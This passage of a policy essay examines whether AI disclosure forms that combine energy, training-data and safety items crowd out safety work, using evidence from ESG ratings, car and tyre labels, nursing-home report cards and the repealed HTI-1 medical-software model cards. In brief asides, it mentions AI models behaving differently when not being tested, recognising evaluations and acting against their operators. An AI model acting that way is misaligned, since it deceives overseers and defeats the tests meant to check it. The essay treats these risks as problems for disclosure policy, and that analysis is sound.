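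Investors already use ESG ratings, which combine very different subjects (environmental, social and governance performance) into one grade. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A company in the top tenth on one agency's scale could be below average on another's. Credit ratings, which cover the much clearer subject of default probability, correlate at 0.99.

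To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined them. They then divided the disagreement among three causes:

- **Measurement**, 56%: agencies use different indicators for the same quality. One might judge a company's labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- **Scope**, 38%: agencies include different qualities. One might count lobbying and another ignore it.
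- **Weight**, 6%: agencies give the same qualities different importance.

Differences in weight account for only 6% of the disagreement across all 924 companies, but they can still decide a close contest between two products with opposite strengths, such as the two AI models whose order changed with a slight adjustment. The scores of 20 and 90 also rested on the assumption that someone had measured safety correctly. One agency might count successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards while another read the developer's risk report, and they could disagree about which model was safer before applying any weights. If one agency left out misalignment, the two would also differ in scope.

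Energy scores would be open to disagreement too. In the ESG ratings, the agencies' energy scores had an average correlation of only 0.38, lower than for environmental performance as a whole, perhaps because some differences cancelled out when the agencies combined categories. Energy use is measured in standard units, but an energy score can also depend on what a company plans to do about its consumption.

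Berg and colleagues also found something like a halo effect among professionals. An agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others. After the researchers controlled for company and category, this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. They suggest that it may come from how agencies organise their work, so the finding doesn't prove that analysts make the same mistake as shoppers. Still, a grader who had just given a developer full marks for energy might judge its safety argument more kindly, so assigning a different person to each subject would be a sensible precaution.

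A government could end visible disagreement among raters by requiring one official formula. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage research on better ones. They do think the existing ratings contain useful information, especially about stock returns. Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, favours standardising what companies disclose while leaving its interpretation open. For AI, that would mean every developer disclosing the same detailed items and several competing graders interpreting them, which would suit analysts better than shoppers.

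### Three gaps in data-transparency policy

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* appeared in January 2026 and covers only training data. In it, Shen and colleagues describe three mistaken assumptions: that a disclosure contains what its purpose requires, that companies will disclose accurately, and that people will act on the disclosures. They call the corresponding problems the specification, enforcement and impact gaps.

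California's AB 2013 illustrates the specification gap. Google's brief statement under the law covers all its generative AI services, from advertising and YouTube to Gemini, so a reader can't use it to compare models. The AI developer xAI has sued to block the law, arguing partly that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and does not make clear how the information would help consumers.

Energy and safety items can both leave out what a reader needs to know. Training energy, which the EU's Form requires, helps readers estimate a model's past emissions but not choose the model that will be cheapest to run. Similarly, a list of the risks a developer considered does not show whether the safeguards work. Lawmakers could fix the energy item by requiring a different number, but for severe risk, developers may not yet be able to answer even the right question reliably.

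Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with American food labels, the usual model for AI "nutrition labels". In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up verifying labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Vitamin content is easy to check in a laboratory, but a label can still be wrong if nobody checks it. AI energy figures could be wrong for the same reason. Safety answers would be even harder to check because agencies have few AI experts.

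Penalties contribute to this gap. Shen and colleagues expect California to enforce AB 2013 through its general law on unfair competition, with a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. A developer might rather risk that penalty than disclose information that could be used against it in a copyright lawsuit. The same reasoning applies to a company that knows of a serious weakness in its safeguards, but much less to one that used a lot of electricity.

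The impact gap depends on whether readers have alternatives. Shen and colleagues suggest that every model good at writing news may have been trained on copyrighted work, which would leave a reader who objects with no alternative. Customers who want to save energy can often choose a smaller model. Customers worried about severe risk may find that all the leading models have similar weaknesses, and avoiding those models would not protect anyone from what other people do with them.

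Companies may also adapt to a disclosure rule without improving anything. After the United States required food labels to list sesame as an allergen, companies listed it as an ingredient in more products, since they were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting it than for leaving it out. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by listing every risk it can think of, and readers couldn't tell which ones it had found in its own tests.

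Shen and colleagues recommend that each disclosure focus on a clear policy objective, because one "aimed at addressing too many things may cause confusion". This is a direct objection to combined forms, though they did not test it on readers. Their other recommendations fit a combined form more easily. They want a common format, a single website for all submissions, and more help for journalists, researchers and nonprofits who can interpret the answers. One website could hold the energy, data and safety disclosures for every model without putting them all on the same page.

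## What happened when cars, tyres, nursing homes and medical software were labelled

Safety has not visibly suffered from sharing a label with easier subjects in cars or tyres, where engineers had agreed on ways to test it. The clearest evidence of crowding out comes from American nursing homes, where some kinds of care got worse after the government began publishing scores for other kinds. Because the published scores left out the care that got worse, this evidence is a stronger warning about forms that omit safety than about forms that include it.

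| Label | Subjects | Who measures safety or quality |
|---|---|---|
| US new-car sticker | Price, fuel economy, origin of parts, crash protection | Government, in its own crash tests |
| EU tyre label | Fuel efficiency, wet grip, noise | Manufacturers, using a test set by law |
| US nursing-home report card | Selected measures of residents' health | Mostly the homes themselves |
| US medical-software attributes (HTI-1) | Funding, purpose, training data, validity, risks | Developers, with no common test |

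### The American new-car sticker

Every new car sold in the United States must have a window sticker. A 1958 law required it to show the price and equipment, and Congress later added three more subjects. A 1975 energy law, passed after the Arab oil embargo, required fuel economy figures. From October 1994, carmakers also had to state what share of a car's parts came from the United States and Canada, where they assembled it, and where its engine and transmission came from. Cars built from September 2007 also had to show crash-test star ratings.

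Safety information appeared on the sticker about 30 years after energy information. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had published crash-test results since the late 1970s and summarised them in stars since the early 1990s, so a lack of measurements can't explain the delay. Each subject seems to have been added when enough members of Congress supported it, much as in the American AI bills.

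When Congress added the stars, it required them to take up at least 8% of the sticker's area, or a rectangle of 4½ by 3½ inches. A carmaker can't shrink them below that size to make room for more flattering information, and it must state on the sticker if NHTSA hasn't tested the model.

NHTSA, rather than the carmaker, produces the safety rating on the sticker. It buys the cars and pays laboratories to crash them. Sensors in the dummies record the forces on the head, chest and other parts of the body, and a formula turns the readings into a probability of serious injury and then into stars. Carmakers have more control over the fuel economy figures, because they run most of those tests themselves and the Environmental Protection Agency repeats only some of them. In 2012 Hyundai and Kia admitted overstating the fuel economy of about 900,000 vehicles. A company can distort the energy item on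 this sticker more easily than the safety item, whereas the usual fear about AI is that companies will find the safety item easier to distort.

Crashing a car head-on into a fixed barrier, as NHTSA does, is like crashing it into an identical car, so frontal star ratings can be compared only between cars within about 250 pounds of each other. A light car with five stars may protect its driver less well than a heavy car with four if the two collide. By the mid-2000s, nearly every model earned four or five stars, so the ratings gave buyers little help in choosing until NHTSA made the tests harder for 2011 models. An AI safety grade based on a fixed set of tests would go out of date much faster, since models now reach near-top scores on some tests within months.

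The best evidence on whether buyers use the sticker is about the parts label, the item least relevant to safety. NHTSA evaluated that label in 2001 and found that more than three-quarters of the consumers it surveyed did not know it existed. If so few people noticed the parts figures, the figures can't have distracted many buyers from other information. But NHTSA did the survey six years before the stars were added to the sticker, so it could not test whether the two competed for buyers' attention.

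Carmakers could have traded safety for fuel economy, because a heavier car burns more fuel but usually protects its own occupants better. Cars still became much safer over these decades. The sticker was only partly responsible, since binding safety standards, lawsuits and separate crash tests by an insurers' institute also put pressure on carmakers. AI developers face much weaker versions of those pressures, so a combined label would need to have more influence on its own.

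### The EU tyre label

Since November 2012, the EU's tyre label has graded both fuel efficiency and wet grip, a safety measure of how well a tyre brakes on a wet road. It also gives the noise the tyre makes outside the car, in decibels.

A tyre's fuel efficiency and wet grip conflict. As the tyre rolls, its rubber bends and recovers with every turn and loses some energy as heat, so rubber that loses less energy saves fuel. But grip also depends on losing energy as the tread deforms around small bumps in the road, so a tyre that sprang back almost perfectly would skid in the rain.

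Chemists partly overcame this trade-off because the two losses happen at very different rates. At about 70 kilometres an hour, each part of the tyre bends roughly ten times a second, while the surface of a sliding tread meets tiny bumps thousands of times a second or more. Replacing much of the carbon black in the tread with silica produces a rubber that loses little energy in slow bending and a lot in fast deformation. Michelin was selling such tyres in the early 1990s, long before the label. In terms of the multitask model, the new rubber made work on energy and work on safety compete less.

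A tyre's fuel grade is based on the force needed to keep it rolling, divided by the load on it. Under the current label, a car tyre earns an A if it needs no more than 6.5 kilograms of force per tonne, and a D if it needs between 9.1 and 10.5. For a car weighing 1.5 tonnes, overcoming rolling resistance takes about 2.7 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres with tyres rated at 6.5, and 4.3 with tyres rated at 10.5.

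Testers grade wet grip by comparing the tyre with a standard reference tyre under set conditions. An A means the tyre scores at least 1.55 times as high as the reference, and an E means 1.09 times or less. A tyre that barely earns an A stops in about 30% less distance than the best E tyre.

Tyre engineers therefore never needed an absolute unit of road safety. AI testers could copy them by running every new model and one fixed reference model through the same tests. The comparison would be less reliable for AI, because a model may recognise the tests or have seen them in training. Wet grip is also a single ability, whereas AI safety involves several, and a model that beats the reference model on refusing dangerous requests might do worse on obeying its operators.

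When the European Commission reviewed the label in 2017, tyres on the market had moved towards better grades for both fuel efficiency and wet grip. Tyres with an A for both were still rare, as the engineering would predict. The label may not have caused the improvement, because EU rules also set limits on rolling resistance and minimum levels of wet grip in the same years. The wet-grip minimums also stopped manufacturers from sacrificing too much grip for a better fuel grade. An AI disclosure without a binding safety standard would lack that protection.

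The EU tyre label leaves out how long a tyre lasts and how much rubber it sheds. When the EU revised the label in 2020, it told the Commission to add mileage and abrasion once reliable and reproducible tests existed. A United Nations forum on vehicle rules agreed on an abrasion test for car tyres in 2024. Mileage is harder to test because it depends heavily on the driver, the road and the car.

Waiting for a good test was sensible, since a bad one would have ranked tyres wrongly. But in the meantime, a manufacturer could improve its fuel grade by using a thinner tread, which lowers rolling resistance but wears out sooner, and buyers couldn't see how long the tread would last. If lawmakers applied the same rule to AI, energy would go on the label now, while the risk that a model acts against its operators might be left off indefinitely. The label would then give developers a reason to work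 on energy but not on that risk.

### Report cards for nursing homes

American nursing homes offer the most direct test of crowding out, because state inspectors checked many kinds of care that the published scores left out. In April 2002 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health programmes, began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in Colorado, Florida, Maryland, Ohio, Rhode Island and Washington. It began publishing them nationwide that November. The measures included how many residents stayed in bed all day or needed help with daily activities.

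CMS published only a few scores because inspectors check about 190 items in each home and families found the results hard to compare. The short list solved that problem but gave homes a reason to concentrate on what was listed.

*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that quality at nursing homes improved on the reported items and worsened on the unreported ones. It found no evidence that the homes had cut staff or other resources for care, so they appear to have moved effort from unreported items to reported ones.

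*How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, a companion paper by Lu, shows how this kind of test works. It covers 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002, when some states had the report cards and others did not. It leaves out states that had already introduced report cards of their own. The basic calculation is

effect = (change after April in the six pilot states) − (change after April in the other states)

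The subtraction removes the effect of nationwide changes, such as inspectors becoming stricter. It works only if citations in the two groups of states would otherwise have followed the same path. Citations moved in parallel before April, then rose in the pilot states and fell elsewhere.

Some published scores improved quickly. The share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, or 22% of its average level, and fewer residents stayed in bed all day. Residents' depression, their ability to move from a bed to a chair, and how much help they needed with daily activities did not change significantly. Lu suggests that nursing homes put less effort into measures that are costly to improve or that families value less. Publishing a score may therefore not be enough to prompt work on an item that is hard to improve.

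Meanwhile, inspectors issued an average of 1.2 more citations per visit for care below the minimum standard. Most of the increase was in citations about residents' quality of life and how the home was run. Citations for aspects of clinical care that the report cards left out hardly changed.

Lu tentatively attributes the difference to how closely the unreported work was related to the reported work. Tasks that shared staff time and routines with the published measures benefited. For example, a nurse who takes residents to the toilet more often may also notice that one is drinking too little. Other tasks, such as organising activities, only competed for the same hours. This is the best real-world support for the idea that an AI form's effect depends on which items share work, as training-data records and safety tests do.

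The companion paper also tests whether a sense of mission protects unreported work. The 1,035 nonprofit homes in its sample had fewer citations than for-profit homes overall but reacted to the report cards in much the same way. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on unreported items. These results are a reason not to rely on AI safety researchers' commitment to protect work that a form leaves out, even though many of them care about their work regardless of what is reported.

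Residents may not have been worse off overall. Lu points out that the reported items may have mattered most for residents' health, in which case concentrating on them could have been a good use of limited staff. Citations record only failures to meet a minimum standard, so they can't show a small decline in care that still met it.

### Why another study found unreported care improving

*Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (Werner, Konetzka and Kruse, 2009) found a more favourable result for post-acute care, the short-term care patients receive after leaving hospital. Unreported care improved on average after public reporting began. The improvement was largest in nursing homes that scored well on the reported measures or had raised those scores considerably. In low-scoring homes, unreported care stayed the same or got worse.

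The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem, because the researchers measured different things. Werner and colleagues looked at the clinical care of short-stay patients. The inspections Lu used covered the whole home, including its food, activities and management, and the decline was mostly outside clinical care. A home could easily have become better at treating patients after surgery while offering its long-term residents fewer activities.

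The studies also cover different periods. Lu's companion paper covers only the first months after publication, when homes had little time to hire or train anyone and may have had to take hours from other work. A study that follows homes for several years can also detect slower changes, such as better management. One related study of this kind, *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care*, used patient records and Medicare claims from 1999 to 2005. The difference in periods is another reason to expect crowding out to be worst when an AI form is new.

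Both kinds of data have weaknesses. Homes report much of the patient information themselves, and *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites earlier research that found substantial underreporting on at least some measures. A home can appear to improve just by reporting fewer of its problems. Inspectors are more independent, but homes can prepare for them. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that homes improve their care around an inspection and then lose nearly all of the improvement. Inspectors may therefore see better care than residents usually get, though this would bias Lu's comparison only if the report cards changed how homes prepared.

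The difference between strong and weak nursing homes may be the most useful finding for AI. If a new item on the form helped well-organised companies and hurt struggling ones, an average across all developers could still show no crowding out. The companies most likely to be hurt would also have the least safety work to spare.

### Whether families used the scores

Phone calls to CMS about nursing homes more than doubled after the 2002 launch, and visits to its web page on nursing-home quality increased tenfold. Lu found that demand for places became sensitive to changes in the scores. But according to LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the original report cards had little effect on which homes people chose, partly because the cards contained so much information.

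In December 2008, Medicare replaced this format with a summary rating of one to five stars. Researchers who adjusted for other factors found that one-star homes then lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained 6.4%, while homes in between changed little. The homes had therefore started shifting their effort years before most families paid close attention. An AI developer might react to an item because regulators, journalists or rivals will see it, even if hardly any customers do.

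Lu (2023) told the US Senate's Committee on Aging that disclosure can also lead providers to choose healthier patients to improve their own scores. The companion paper found no sign of this among nursing homes in 2002. AI developers could do something similar much more easily by choosing which tests to run, unless the form specifies the tests.

The neglected items in nursing homes had no published score, whereas a combined AI form would have a safety item. Publishing a score that measures safety well would put safety among the items that benefit from disclosure. But if officials and readers can't tell a strong safety answer from a weak one, the item may give developers little more reason to work on safety than if it were missing, and safety would then be neglected as the unscored nursing-home items were.

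### What HTI-1 required of medical software

The US government has also tried a disclosure form for AI. The HTI-1 rule, issued by the federal office that certifies health software (ONC, 2024), required information about predictive tools, such as alerts that a patient may be developing sepsis, in certified products. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

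From January 2025, users had to be able to see 31 "source attributes" for each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, lists what they covered: who built and paid for the tool, its purpose and intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer validated it and would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks, so the rule required some safety work as well as disclosure.

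HTI-1 therefore combined training data and safety, but not energy. Some items, such as the funder's name, took a minute to answer, while others required a study. For several of the hardest items, including tests on data from outside the developer's own sources, the rule let the software show that the information was not available. Developers could then complete the card without running the test that a hospital would most want to see. The EU's Form has a similar "N/A" option for energy.

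In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic against the records of their own patients. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and performed substantially worse than the developer had reported. The researchers could measure this because a sepsis alert makes a narrow prediction that can later be checked. Most of what a general-purpose model does has no list of correct outcomes to check against, and waiting for a catastrophe is not an acceptable way to test a developer's estimate of the risk.

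Little is publicly known about how carefully developers filled in the 31 attributes, or whether they completed the easy ones better than the hard ones. Hospitals could see the cards, but no public website collected them for researchers to compare. The requirement had also been in force for less than a year when the government proposed to end it.

### The repeal of the model cards

ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) set out the HTI-5 proposal on 22 December 2025. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. To justify its proposal on AI model cards, the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

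The office finalized the proposal in October 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule removed only 14 criteria, 20 fewer than proposed, but still ended the entire model-card requirement. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, and most of the other changes are unrelated to AI.

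ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that with fewer requirements, developers "will have more time to support providers' specific technological needs". This applies a version of the crowding-out argument to paperwork of every kind. The office treated the whole form as a burden on more useful work, rather than treating the easier items as a distraction from the safety items.

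Nonalgorithmic reports that the office also said clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. This is plausible, because a busy doctor has no time to study a tool's training data. But most public commenters opposed the removal, and some argued that the cards were meant for the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. Those teams could use a card to question a supplier before purchase and check its claims later. Almost any detailed safety disclosure will look like a failure if it is judged by whether the busiest readers use it.

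The repeal removed both the cards and the developers' duty to manage risks. Pennic notes that it also ends federal certification audits of whether developers monitor their tools for declining performance. A hospital can still demand the cards and risk management in its contract, but a small hospital may have little power to insist. Combining subjects in one rule can help a safety duty become law, but the duty can then be repealed along with the paperwork if a government decides the paperwork isn't worthwhile.

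Government checks can produce information that a developer's own card would not contain. In Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments in advance, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to Nonalgorithmic. This means the clinicians reversed about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved. They could do this because each request was a separate decision that a qualified person could re-examine. There is no equivalent set of cases to recheck for a claim that a general-purpose model is unlikely to turn against its operators.

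## How the design of the form changes the result

Congress kept crash-test star ratings prominent on American car stickers by setting a minimum size for them. Drafters of an AI form can also keep safety answers prominent, but they first have to decide whether to put energy, training data and safety on the same form.

### The case for combining

A single form is easier to find than separate documents. Blankvoort and colleagues had to search the web, ask chatbots and look through model repositories to find five training-data documents, and recommend that the AI Office host all the summaries on one portal. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) go further and propose one public report per model, with 100 standard items on energy, data, risk and other subjects. Oliver and Bommasani give a similar reason for the EU's Model Documentation Form, which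 lets companies compile what the Act requires "in a single place".

One set of answers can satisfy several laws. Bommasani and colleagues compared their 100 items with six government policies as they stood in February 2024. Together, the policies covered 43 of the items, and the draft AI Act alone covered 30. A company that had completed the 100-item report could reuse its answers to those items.

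Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a machine-readable "nutrition label" for bias, energy and data provenance. Every country would receive the same file and apply its own legal limits to it. Wasi and colleagues argue that small companies would gain most, because they now face several incompatible sets of rules. The data section could also record how the developer filtered its data and checked for poisoning (material planted to corrupt a model), which a safety team needs to know too.

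Their short sample label also shows how safety could get less detail than other topics on a combined form. The label describes a model that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. It lists 75 tons of carbon dioxide for training and two bias scores to two decimal places, but its whole entry on limitations is "not validated for pediatric patients". The full version has fields for vulnerabilities and safeguards, so the imbalance comes partly from shortening the label.

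The political argument for combining the disclosures, that a mixed bill attracts more supporters, has weakened. Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, backed the September 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which did not mention energy or training data. After that summer's incidents, safety alone could unite a broad coalition. But signing a letter is much easier than passing a law, and Congress has not yet adopted the binding standards its backers requested.

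### The case for separating

Safety disclosures need different experts from energy disclosures and go out of date faster. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors with expertise in AI evaluation, security and company governance. They warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them, whereas the energy used in a finished training run doesn't change. A form with one timetable for both subjects would either make energy staff keep refiling the same number or leave the safety section out of date.

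The subjects also apply to different companies. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Other providers would leave most of the safety section blank on a combined form, and readers might get used to that.

Training-data and safety disclosures also need different levels of secrecy, which is another reason to separate them. Rights holders get little use from a list of data sources they can't see, but some safety results are dangerous to publish. A single file containing both needs either heavy redaction or restricted access, and restricting access would hide the data list as well.

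These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Combining the disclosures helps mostly because there is one set of records to keep and one place for readers to look, and neither requires a single document. Separate documents based on shared records would keep most of those benefits, but they would not give a small team more time, so the details of the design still matter.

### Design choices and their costs

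The table shows which kinds of crowding out each design choice could reduce. These are judgements based on how each choice works, since nobody appears to have tested these choices on AI disclosures.

| Design choice | Drafters omit safety | Developers answer badly | Developers do less safety work | Readers overlook safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate documents, one index page | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
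| Minimum standard for each part | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Separate grades | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| "Not measured, because" answers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Confidential version for regulators | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Independent safety audit | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Adding items in stages | May make it worse | Yes | Partly | No |

An index page would list every model and link to its energy, data and safety documents. Each document could then have its own authors, readers and deadline, and staggered deadlines would let a small team spread out the work. The FTC's central website under H.R. 8094 could work this way. Someone would have to keep the links current. Many visitors would still open only the energy page, so the index should show an overdue safety document as prominently as an energy figure.

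A minimum score for each part of the form would stop developers from offsetting a weak safety answer with a strong energy one. In the earlier example, Model A had the better average even though it scored only 20 for safety. If the minimum were 40, Model A would fail and Model B would barely pass.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) shows how to write a minimum for safety answers. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Each of its 28 criteria sets a minimum requirement and a more demanding one for full credit. For example, a developer must at least state how many questions the model answered. For full credit, a developer that used only some of a test's questions must also explain how it chose them.

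The drawback is that developers may do only the minimum. A complete answer also doesn't mean that a model is safe, or even that the tests were good. A report can meet STREAM even if its tests are badly flawed, provided it gives outsiders enough detail to notice the flaws.

Separate grades would prevent an average from hiding a weak part. Blankvoort and colleagues graded each section of the training-data summaries as well as the whole. For usefulness, Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored 100% on general information and zero on scraped data, the only one of the two scores that would matter to a publisher looking for its own articles.

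Grading takes staff time, and a safety grade is easy to misunderstand. If an official gives an A for a full account of a dangerous model, a customer may think the A means the model is safe. The label would have to say "safety reporting" or use words instead of letters.

If the form required developers to write "not measured" and give a reason for any item they hadn't measured, drafters could include an item before every developer can answer it. Developers could also answer honestly instead of offering a vague assurance. Bommasani and colleagues recommend keeping unanswered fields in the report, with a reason where possible, such as the cost of producing the information or the risk of a lawsuit.

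Developers could abuse this option. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, a study of animal research papers, found only three with a reporting checklist. The checklists did not always match the papers, and important information, such as the animals' health, was missing or marked "not relevant". The researchers suspected that the people filling in the checklists had spent very little time on them or knew little about animal welfare. An AI form could discourage abuse of the option by also requiring the developer to state what it did instead and when it expects to have a measurement.

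A good answer to a safety question may be dangerous to publish, which a confidential version of the form can address. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that companies give their full methods and results to a government AI safety institute, which has no product to sell and would write the public summary. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a less demanding arrangement, in which the company writes the report and an independent body confirms in the report that it has received the missing details.

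Voluntary promises to share information with governments are often too vague to replace a rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on their commitments to share information with governments and the industry, and 7 of them got 25% or less. OpenAI got 10%, because it mentioned working with governments without specifying what it would tell them. A confidential version of the form would require the public to trust the officials who read it, and a leak could help attackers. The confidential version would also be much less useful if companies could redact the regulator's copy, as H.R. 8094 would allow.

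Of these choices, an independent audit is the most likely to reveal that a developer has cut its safety work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and see how a company allocates its computing power, as well as read its test results. They describe four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for all developers of frontier models. At the next level, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors at the top level could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the two highest levels.

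Audits could also crowd out safety work, because the people best able to answer an auditor's questions are the ones running the safety tests. There are too few qualified auditors, and an auditor paid by the company may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise" and propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in 2028, will make these problems more urgent.

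Adding items in stages would spare developers from answering questions that nobody yet knows how to answer well. McCaslin and colleagues started with chemical and biological tests partly because experts agree more about which levels of ability are dangerous in those fields than in many others. Wasi and colleagues suggest changing the core of their label only every few years and updating specialised modules more often, so that companies don't have to keep redoing their paperwork.

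Drafters may never add the hardest items to the form, as mileage may never appear on the EU tyre label. They could avoid this by including a misalignment item from the start, requiring a written argument at first and test results once good tests exist. They could also put safety on the form first and add energy later.

### When better energy measurement makes the imbalance worse

Better energy figures would be useful to customers and climate researchers. According to *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), the industry has no widely used standard energy label, and there is no evidence on how well such labels work. Wasi and colleagues propose that every developer report the energy its model uses in operation, along with the task, hardware and measurement method.

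If regulators and customers trusted those figures, they could reward efficient models more strongly. In the earlier worked example of the multitask model, raising the energy reward by 50% halved safety effort when energy and safety work competed. Readers might also focus more on a trustworthy number and less on the uncertain safety answer beside it.

But better measurement can also reduce the work of reporting. Suppose the form requires only one energy figure, with no rating, and software now collects the meter readings automatically. If the effort needed for the energy item fell from 0.2 units to 0.05, safety effort in the same model would rise from 0.9 to 0.975. The imbalance grows when better measurement leads to a larger reward for energy, and shrinks when it only makes the figure easier to produce.

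A larger reward for energy would do little harm if a company had separate teams for energy and safety, or if better safety tests let regulators reward good safety work more strongly too. Wasi and colleagues want governments and industry to fund both energy measurement and adversarial testing, which seems wiser than delaying progress on energy until safety catches up.

### Rewriting a vague safety answer

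A developer asked about biological risk might write: "The model was extensively tested, and we consider the remaining risk low." Nobody could prove this wrong. An answer that follows STREAM's main ideas might read as follows, with an invented company, test and results:

> In October 2026, the testing firm Norvale gave Model X, build 4, version 2.1 of its Laboratory Troubleshooting Test. We switched off the model's safety filters for the test. The test has 200 questions, and the model had to select every correct option to get a question right. It averaged 48% over ten runs, ranging from 45% to 51%. Forty virologists averaged 40%. Before the test, we told the national AI safety institute that a score below 30% would be strong evidence that the model could not give expert laboratory advice. The model scored higher, so we cannot rule out that it can give such advice, and we keep the biology filters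 on for all customers. We attach one typical question but have withheld the other 199 and our instructions to the model because they could help an attacker. The institute has read the withheld material and confirms that our description is accurate.

This answer is less reassuring than the original but far more useful. Another laboratory could ask Norvale for the same version of the test and try to reproduce the score. The institute can confirm that the developer chose the threshold beforehand. If the developer later switches off the biology filters, anyone can cite the reason it gave for keeping them on.

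The way a test is set up can change what its result means. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked reports on three models from spring 2025 against STREAM. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so o3 looked no more capable. When the test's makers later used a harder version that required finding all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

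Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the other three. Readers of Google's chart could see that Gemini had improved, but not that it was already at about expert level.

Every report failed the same seven of the 23 summarised criteria. For instance, none included an example question or stated what result would show that the developer's conclusion was wrong. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so the gaps were probably larger in other reports.

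The rewritten answer takes more work than the vague one, but most of that work is testing. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences. The method suits a test with questions and a score. An answer about misalignment would still need a longer argument, because the model might behave differently when it isn't being tested, and no threshold can rule that out.

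### A trial that could measure crowding out

Regulators could randomly assign developers to different forms to find out whether combined forms weaken safety answers. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) ran a similar trial on reports of animal research, described in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to complete a checklist showing where they had reported each item in a set of guidelines, and handled the other group's manuscripts as usual. Reviewers who did not know which group a paper belonged to then scored the 672 papers the journal accepted.

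The checklist hardly helped. No paper in either group followed the guidelines fully, and reporting clearly improved on only one of the 38 items. That item covered facts such as the animals' food, water and lighting, which authors reported adequately in 52% of papers without the checklist and 74% with it. The journal never compared the checklists with the papers. Hair and colleagues concluded that requesting a checklist without checking it against the paper has little or no effect, and that guidelines with fewer items are generally better.

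A trial of AI disclosure forms would need three groups: one completing only a safety form, one completing separate forms on energy, training data and safety, and one answering the same items on a single form. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the extra work weakens safety answers, and comparing the last two would show whether combining the forms makes any further difference. Without the safety-only group, the trial could find no difference even if the energy and data items weakened safety answers equally in both remaining groups.

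Before scoring, someone outside the trial would remove the energy and data answers, company names and any formatting that revealed the group. Two safety experts would then score each safety answer independently, and a third would settle disagreements, as in the PLOS ONE trial. The organisers should publish the scoring rules beforehand and balance the groups by company size, since small developers are the most likely to be short of staff. Developers would log their hours on safety tests and on writing separately, so that the trial could distinguish weaker answers from weaker safety work.

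The main obstacle is the number of developers. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between developers. The two numbers in brackets give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If d is 0.5, each group needs 63 developers, or 189 in all. There are far fewer companies at the frontier, so most of the participants would have to be smaller.

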